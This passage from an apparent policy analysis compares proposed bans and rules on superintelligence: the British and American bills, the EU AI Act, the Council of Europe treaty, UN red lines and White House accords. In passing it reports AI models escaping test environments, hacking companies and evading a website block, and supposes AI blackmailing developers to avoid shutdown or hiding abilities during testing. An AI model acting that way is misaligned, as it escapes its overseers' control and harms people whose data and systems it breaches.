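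The UK government's earlier statements suggest little interest in a new AI law. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department, wrote that the UK already complies with its human-rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026)). But that Act binds only public authorities, and private companies do nearly all AI development. The committee's report describes this as one of the gaps in protection. After the report came out, a government spokesperson acknowledged that AI brings risks and said Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*.

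Sobel accused ministers of lacking urgency. He said that if they took a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry, they would notice the growing risks too late, the Turkish broadcaster TRT reported in *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

Another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a similar position without relying on rights. It called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, stop a model's release and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. It argued from public safety and economic growth, and calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years if people trusted it enough to use it (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Even the case for Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence includes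 a security argument, with a PoliticsHome article in support of the bill calling superintelligence "an international security problem". British politicians can evidently support strong restrictions for several reasons at once, so it would be hard to prove that rights were the deciding one.

### A treaty that asks governments to consider bans

The committee also urged Britain to set a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. It covers the whole life of an AI system and requires countries to protect dignity, equality, privacy and access to remedies.

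Article 16 is the closest the Council of Europe's AI convention comes to a ban. It requires each country to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI if it considers them incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that held an inquiry, concluded that no ban was necessary and published its reasons would have complied. The article also refers to uses of AI, so a campaigner would have to argue that running a superintelligence at all is a use that violates rights.

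The treaty has wide exceptions. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human-rights law. It does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

That last condition matters more after the incidents of 2026. A model that breaks out of a test and takes private data from another organisation may well interfere with somebody's privacy. A country that has joined the treaty could therefore have to address the risks of testing powerful models before their release. But if a system improved itself inside a laboratory and stayed there, it would be harder to show that the testing could affect anyone's rights.

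The UK, the United States and the EU signed the convention on the day it opened. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025, but China has not signed. Signing does not commit a country to carrying out the treaty, and the UK is among the signatories that have not ratified it. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It was not yet in force when the Joint Committee reported (Mondaq).

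Countries that ratify the treaty can apply its obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures to deal with them. This flexibility probably made it easier for the United States to sign, but it also makes ratification weak evidence of how strictly a country will treat its AI laboratories.

### Why the EU bans uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more force. It applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell there, and it already bans some kinds of AI. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table lists the practices banned by the original Article 5 and the rights each ban mainly protects.

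| Banned practice | Main rights protected |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people subliminally or deceptively in ways that cause significant harm | Freedom of thought |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to cause such harm | Equality |
| Scoring people's social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment | Equality and privacy |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Presumption of innocence |
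| Building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately | Privacy |
| Inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Privacy |
| Using biometrics to infer race, religion or similar traits | Equality and privacy |
| Identifying people's faces live in public for the police, with exceptions | Privacy and freedom of assembly |

Two more bans were due in December 2026, but as The Next Web points out, none of the Act's bans limits how capable a system may be. A company may build a system far more intelligent than any human if nobody uses it for a banned purpose and the company meets the Act's other requirements.

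This is partly because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, as a kind of product-safety law that sorts AI systems by their intended use. That approach suits most rights problems. The same face-recognition software can unlock its owner's phone or help police identify everyone at a protest, so banning the software would be excessive when a law can ban one use of it. But the approach is a poor fit for loss of control, where the danger comes from the system's own abilities, whatever its maker intended.

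Legislators partly fixed this during the negotiations by adding rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), for every token (a short piece of text) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

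A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the figure implies, and the Commission can apply the same rules to smaller models that seem dangerous. The developer then has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

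This part of the Act does address loss of control. Its definition of systemic risk covers threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or act in ways their makers did not intend. A July 2025 code of practice to help companies comply lists loss of control as one of four risks developers should assess. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses.

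So the EU already has a legal basis for keeping a dangerous model off its market. But training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only triggers duties, and a company that meets them may go on to train a model a thousand times larger. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble says the largest models should always be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers such a model if a company keeps it for its own research.

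### The UN's red lines

The strongest statement from a UN rights official came in September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN human-rights chief, warned the Human Rights Council that AI might threaten humanity's existence. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes from its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, The Next Web reports. He asked the countries involved in developing AI to agree on red lines, with independent checks instead of reports from the companies themselves.

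This test avoids having to define superintelligence, because inspectors can look for particular behaviour. OpenAI's models had already met the first half of the test in July. However, inspectors may not learn that a system can escape until it does, which is tolerable with today's models but perhaps not with a superintelligence. A system that hid its abilities during testing would also pass.

Türk treated loss of control as a human-rights issue, raising it in his regular update to the Council among threats to rights that he called "unfamiliar, even unprecedented". He also complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI. That concern is closer to the arguments from domination and self-government than to the right to life.

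But neither his office nor the Human Rights Council can order anyone to act. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026. Four months before that deadline, The Next Web found no such agreement.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The resolution, quoted in *With Superhuman AI in Sight*, called on countries to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". A superintelligence might well fit this description if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control one. But the resolution is not binding and covers only civilian AI. It would also apply to the use of such a system, and by then its makers might already have lost control.

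UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also says responsibility must always lie with people or organisations, AI should not have legal personality, and machines should not, as a rule, make life-and-death decisions. A government could use these principles against a superintelligence that acts on its own. They are less useful against one that gives advice, because a minister who always follows the advice is still formally responsible for the decisions.

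Some proposals for stronger UN action come from outside the human-rights system. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a UN convention to manage the risks of AGI and share its benefits fairly, and for a study of a possible UN agency. It draws on a report to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, and compares AGI to the nuclear arms race.

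### Is losing control a rights question?

These documents repeatedly cite privacy, equality and the right to a remedy because people can already show that AI has harmed them in these areas. A worker disciplined because of faulty monitoring software, for example, can be identified and may have a legal claim. Regulators also know how to handle such cases. The UK's data protection regulator told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq. No one could honestly say that current legislation can meet the challenges of superintelligence.

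Campaigners also have a reason to keep the discussion on present harms. Privacy International wants governments to hold AI to the same human-rights rules as any other technology, and it worries about systems that already make decisions about welfare and immigration. A debate about extinction could take attention away from those systems. Mollick told the MPs they had to deal with both problems, though he admitted this was very hard.

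Arguments about familiar rights extend fairly directly to loss of control. The Joint Committee said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not make an automated decision meaningfully human. For example, an official who approves whatever a computer recommends about somebody's benefits is not really deciding anything. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory whose staff approve changes that a superintelligence makes to itself and that none of them understands, but there nominal supervision would fail to protect everyone's rights rather than one claimant's.

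This argument would let a government restrict superintelligence without first proving that it would kill people. It would also support a measure weaker than a ban, such as a rule that people must understand and be able to reverse what the system does. That might be impossible with a true superintelligence, in which case the rule would be a ban in practice.

Such a rule would be harder to extend to the state itself. The AI Act does not apply to AI made only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out defence and lets governments exempt national security. An army that built a superintelligence could therefore fall outside both laws, although its government would still have to uphold people's right to life.

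## Bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States

Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, the week before his committee's report came out. The bill would make it a crime for anyone, including the army, to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Neither bill has become law.

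ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the British bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence in almost the same words, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), but the bill may differ from the draft elsewhere.

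### What a superintelligence could do to the state

The British definition of superintelligence considers only what a system could do to the authorities, whereas most definitions compare a machine with the human mind. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

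This means judges do not have to decide whether a machine thinks better than people do. A system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove but could not act outside its laboratory would be legal, while a much less intelligent system that could disable police communications across the country might not be.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so prosecutors would have to argue from weaker evidence, such as how well the system hacks computers in a test. Direct evidence would come only after the system had defeated the army, when the authorities could no longer enforce the ban.

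### Precursors in the British draft

The draft therefore restricts several precursors as well. The Home Secretary could add others by regulation.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips and data centres built mainly for AI | Makes designated providers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Dangerous skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, and developing weapons or similar technology, all with little human involvement | Requires precautions against improving these skills, and makes it a crime to improve them deliberately |
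| Automated AI research | AI doing much of the work of AI research with "material autonomy" | Makes it a crime to pursue this |

The rules on skills would affect companies most. Anyone who deliberately makes a model materially better at hacking would commit the same offence as someone who sets out to build a superintelligence. A developer who does so by accident could be guilty of recklessness. The draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk, but a court would still have to find that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have taken that risk.

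These skills are hard to separate from useful ones, because a model that gets better at finding software faults for engineers to fix also gets better at finding faults to exploit. ControlAI anticipated this, and the draft requires developers to manage ordinary abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones. If applied strictly, that rule could stop most progress in AI programming tools, even though none of them come close to threatening the armed forces.

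Before making the rules on precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address, why they should work and why they restrict no more than necessary. The explanation would have to be reviewed at least every six months. These requirements resemble the proportionality test, but ministers would assess their own rules.

Under the clause on automated research, an AI has material autonomy if it shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The human supervision Anthropic provides when Claude "leads" a research task would not be enough, so the company would probably have to add approvals before each important stage, which would slow the work. It would also have to ensure its staff understood what they were approving.

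### Penalties and inspections

An individual who broke the main ban could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a daily fine while the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the main fine could reach £2 billion and the daily fine about £2.7 million. The court would also order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence.

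Good intentions are no defence to deliberately developing a superintelligence, so a laboratory could still be convicted even if it hoped to cure diseases or followed a voluntary safety code.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without its owner being allowed to watch or record the test, which would make it harder for companies to train models to pass. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no rules. ControlAI also included some protection from prosecution for companies that report accidents after taking the required precautions. That might encourage companies to look harder for incidents like those OpenAI discovered months late.

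### A British ban and foreign laboratories

The ban would apply only to work done in the United Kingdom, including any project that carried out a substantial part of its technical, computing or organisational steps there. A London laboratory that designed a superintelligence and trained it in a Norwegian data centre would probably commit an offence, but a company that did all its work in California would not.

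ControlAI proposes a treaty to address this problem. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and measures to make other countries join. The British government would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report to Parliament annually on its progress.

The bill would require the government to seek a treaty, but not to secure one. The Home Secretary could comply by holding two meetings a year, even without persuading anyone. The domestic ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not any other country had agreed to stop.

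### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September as "forthcoming legislation" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026).

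The sponsors' public definition of superintelligence became narrower between these dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the system must *exceed* human abilities across *most* domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

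In public remarks recorded in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence differently, as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. A highly intelligent system that always obeyed its operators would be legal under that description but banned under the definition in the press release.

The bill would also place a moratorium on AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

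The American bill would impose a halt at the same threshold where the EU's AI Act only imposes duties. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly twice that threshold, so the pause would cover nearly every leading model built since. The pause would also have no fixed end. A president who left posts in the department empty could prolong it for years, perhaps without meaning to, and a secretary who opposed it could raise the threshold until it covered few systems.

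The department would monitor advanced systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who recklessly broke certain rules could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

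The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. This policy could matter more than the British duty to negotiate, because American companies design most of the advanced chips that laboratories in other countries want.

### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so it is a good test case for the three definitions.

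| Definition | Is Astra a superintelligence? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| British bill: can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the authorities | Probably not | How much "circumvent" covers |
| US summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably | Whether "human" means a typical adult or an expert |
| US press release: exceeds humans across most domains | Unclear | The same, and how to count domains |

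Under the British definition, a prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's agents have broken into companies and got around a block on a government website. "Circumvent" is broad enough that it arguably covers a hacker evading the police. But the system must also be able to do serious damage to national security, and stealing data from a company falls well short of that. OpenAI would face more legal risk when it built Astra's successor, since a model materially better at hacking could trigger the precursor rules.

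The "match or exceed" wording is much easier to satisfy. Leading models already write working software and answer difficult questions in medicine and law, and a typical adult can do neither. If the standard is a typical adult, Astra matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and Brockman's remark would make it awkward for OpenAI to deny this. The company has a better defence if the standard is the best expert in each field.

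The words "exceeds" and "most domains" help OpenAI further, because matching people would no longer be enough and somebody would have to decide what counts as a domain. Astra would look less impressive to a court that counted negotiating, teaching a class of eight-year-olds and running a business as three domains and all of mathematics as one than to a court that did the reverse. Two honest experts could reach opposite answers, which is a serious flaw in a law that can send people to prison.

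The American definition is vague about the present, while it is hard to prove that a system meets the British one before a disaster. A definition based on human ability at least lets officials use ordinary tests. Even so, both bills probably depend more on their precursor rules than on their definitions.

### Does the American bill ban today's AI?

In November 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason published Del Schlangen's detailed criticism of the American bill. He argues that the bill would outlaw existing AI because of what future AI might do.

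The bill lists six precursor traits, chosen because they "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these traits, and it would count a company's internal use as deployment.

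Schlangen then quotes the sponsors' own press release, which says that today's models can do both. His argument is therefore simple:

1. The bill bans any system with a listed characteristic.
2. Its sponsors say that today's models have at least two of them.
3. So, on the sponsors' own account, the bill bans today's leading models.

A critic could reply that the characteristics are matters of degree. Lawyers could argue about whether the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic counts as AI "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen answers that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A company might still argue that a model which needs human supervision assists with research rather than automating it, but few executives would want to risk 20 years in prison by relying on that argument.

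Sanders and Casar do not seem to have answered the article directly, but their earlier statements suggest they might accept much of its conclusion. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities besides superintelligence, including the ability to develop biochemical weapons or replace humans in developing new AI. The plan therefore seems to include restricting some existing systems.

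This weakens the charge that the sponsors made a drafting mistake, but it makes their ban harder to justify. Banning models that millions of people already use for work would deprive them of a current benefit, not just the future benefits of a machine that nobody has built, so supporters need stronger evidence that testing or licensing would fail. The pause is also hard to reconcile with the ban on precursors. The pause stops the deployment of unreleased models and the modification of covered ones, which implies that companies could keep running those already on the market. But the ban on precursors forbids companies to possess a model with a listed characteristic, so they could not keep running one.

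The British draft handles this better because it targets work that improves dangerous skills. A company could generally keep its existing models, although an emergency order could still stop their use.

Schlangen's second objection is that the American penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The British draft's penalties do too. Recklessness is a common standard for dangerous activities, and a law that punished only people who intended to build a superintelligence would miss a laboratory that ignored every warning. But the standard is fair only if people can tell which risks they must not take, and the phrase "could lead to" gives an engineer very little guidance.

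In a podcast interview released on 11 November, eight days before the article, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the current bill mentions this term once and never defines it. A skinny bill would have to define it, because programmers at every AI company now use AI to write code, and some of that code goes into training the next model. The British rule requiring approval before each stage could serve as the definition, though a laboratory could satisfy it by having staff approve everything.

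### Security, survival and rights

The British bill is based on national security. Its title includes the word "security", its definition protects the state's authority, and the Home Secretary would enforce it. In his article for PoliticsHome, Sobel asked ministers to make the threat from superintelligence "a national security priority".

Sobel based his bill on security, although he leads Parliament's human-rights committee and could easily have based it on the right to life. He probably expected ministers to find security more persuasive. The European Convention on Human Rights appears once in ControlAI's draft, in a clause that excludes protected speech from the definition of harmful manipulation. Rights therefore limit the ban's scope but are not the stated reason for it.

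The bill still differs from a typical security measure because it applies to the Crown, so a British government could not ban private superintelligence and then build its own. The state would be giving up a possible weapon because it might not be able to control it. This would protect people's lives and their say in government, even though the bill does not mention either as a right.

The argument for the American bill is mainly about human survival. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" when he introduced it, and Casar warned that superintelligence could kill countless people, either under the control of criminals or acting on its own. Neither the bill's summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for the armed forces.

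Sanders's second argument is that a handful of technology executives should not have the power to write their own rules. The press release describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". This argument is close to the philosophical argument from domination. In an earlier bill, published in March (U.S. Congress, 2026), Sanders proposed to stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

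Survival overlaps with the right to life, but people can want humanity to survive without thinking about treaties or legal duties. Both bills would work the same way if no human-rights treaty existed. The bills are good evidence that politicians might restrict superintelligence as a threat to people, but weaker evidence that they will do it because of basic rights.

### Milder bills

Other proposals would let companies keep building more capable AI under tighter supervision. Sobel also proposed an amendment giving the British government an emergency power to shut down AI systems. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability" (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). This definition is narrower than the one in his bill because a system must be able to do all three.

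A power to switch off AI burdens companies less than a ban because it doesn't affect them until an emergency begins. But because it is used only then, it protects people only if officials notice the emergency in time and the system cannot stop them. It would probably work against a hacking agent running in a British data centre, but much less well against a system that had copied itself to computers abroad, which is why Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch needs international agreement. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

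In the United States, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through federal testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A company with billions of dollars in revenue might simply pay the minimum fine, which would be $30 million for a month of violations, but it could not pay to avoid the "corporate death penalty."

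Hawley's bill went to the same Senate committee as Sanders' bill. It had cosponsors from Connecticut, which usually elects Democrats, and Tennessee, which usually elects Republicans. So there is some support in both parties for mandatory testing, but that does not amount to support for a ban.

### Prospects in Britain

The British government opposes Sobel's bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced it that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

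That matches what the government had said a year earlier. When asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied in November 2025 that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about such systems. She said the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously", and pointed to the rules that already apply to AI (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

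The bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. An ordinary MP introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first main debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November 2026. A single MP can block a private member's bill that has not had its debate by objecting to it. There seem to be no reports of a debate or vote that day, so the bill probably did not advance.

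Sobel's supporters have more reason to hope for progress on the issue than for the bill to pass. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they make up fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses, and backing the campaign does not commit them to vote for life sentences. Some Labour members also want the party to honour its election promise to regulate the most powerful AI. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published by LabourList in December 2025, argued that the party should do this by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal.

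Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Sobel wants the government to use that role to start international talks. Ministers could agree to this without passing his bill. They could also adopt individual clauses, such as the register of large computing customers or the emergency orders. Either would be easier to present as a targeted security measure than a ban on a whole kind of AI.

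### Prospects in the United States

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass, although employees of several leading AI companies had endorsed it.

The midterm elections on 3 November improved those odds. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But voters who are angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence.

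The current bills will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, could veto anything that passed.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Extra votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
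| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes for the ban and every member takes part, which favors the sponsors. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. The party's leaders have not promised this. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work from their own committees.

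The bill therefore has almost no chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans do. Casar seems to recognise this, since he thinks his skinny bill against recursive self-improvement might attract Republican votes. That bill would leave most current AI products legal while restricting the process that Good thought would lead to an intelligence explosion. It would need the votes of four Republican senators to get past a filibuster and eleven to override a veto.

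## What the governments in office say and do

President Trump would probably veto an American ban on superintelligence, because he denies that there is much danger. In September 2026 he wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity is a hoax. He added that AI would drive more economic growth than oil, gold or the internet, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian. China's leader, Xi Jinping, says that AI must always remain under human control. The United States and China are the countries most able to build a superintelligence, and neither government has promised to stop anyone from doing so.

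### Growth and rivalry in Washington

Trump gives two reasons for leaving AI companies alone. At his November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He has also said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

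His tone softened a little during the autumn. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but said the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). After a bad enough accident, a president who denies the danger would be more likely to change his mind than one who had already accepted it in order to beat China.

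The administration's actions mostly match these statements. In 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for data centres, and later that year he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Vance's remark about Frankenstein

The remark that sounds most like a call for a halt came from Vice President JD Vance, who said on the business podcast All-In, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September had asked AI companies to slow down together and governments to coordinate controls, including with China.

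NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes the full passage, in which Vance argued against regulation. He complained that AI companies create a danger and then ask for "a one-world governance structure" to deal with it. He said a company that thinks it is building a monster should stop on its own or, if it is too late for that, build defences and share them. He also said that businesses were desperate for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models and could not get them.

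Vance is right that a laboratory whose staff think their work might kill everyone can stop without a law. He also said that people who know Amodei consider his fears sincere. But he left out the problem that Amodei's proposal tries to solve. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, the danger remains and the most worried company loses its influence over it. Only a government can make every company in a country stop at once. Vance also gives companies the duty to protect life, which human-rights law places on the state.

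Two weeks later Vance dismissed the idea that AI could become "Skynet", the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But he warned that the most powerful models already pose significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

He has also expressed a moral worry. In a speech at Samford University, he said robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, and superintelligence could bring either great prosperity or extreme inequality, according to *Вэнс* in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. This worry resembles the philosophical argument from domination, and may be the closest anyone in the administration has come to objecting to superintelligence on grounds of rights. It doesn't lead naturally to a ban, though, because governments can also fight inequality with taxes and labour laws.

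### What the White House has asked of companies

Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The table lists the administration's main measures on advanced AI since June.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Who must obey | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
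| Voluntary government review of new models | June | No company | Cybersecurity |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Nobody | Safety and public trust |
| Order to use the term "super intelligence" | 29 September | Federal agencies | Promoting the technology |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | No company | American leadership |
| Limits on remote access to advanced chips | 16 November | Companies that offer such access | Staying ahead of China |

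Trump signed the accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It fits on one page and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
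4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. No test result obliges a company to stop training. The accord is weaker than even a disclosure duty, because its four layers do not include telling the government about an accident.

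The accord could still do some good. It covers training, which the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't regulate until a model reaches the market, and an outside evaluator may find problems that the company's staff missed. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor might also be sued for deceiving its customers. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did so, the six companies would find it hard to argue that the steps were impossible, because they have already agreed to them.

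The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. It might recommend safety rules, but it is unlikely to recommend that America stop developing superintelligence.

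### The government's new name for AI

In one of his orders of 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law allows. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". So when American officials say "super intelligence", or "SI", they usually mean the AI that people already use.

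This could make it harder to win support for a ban on real superintelligence. Another order issued the same day puts an AI chatbot on America.gov, the website for federal services. If the government calls that chatbot super intelligence, some voters will think that Sanders and Casar want to take it away from them.

The order on the name also calls for a federal definition of SI within 60 days, by 28 November. Lawmakers could use that definition in a ban if it covered only systems far beyond human ability, but the term would be almost useless in law if it covered all AI.

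### Human control in Beijing

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The wording comes from the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Taken literally, Xi's statement rules out a singularity, and Trump has said nothing as clear.

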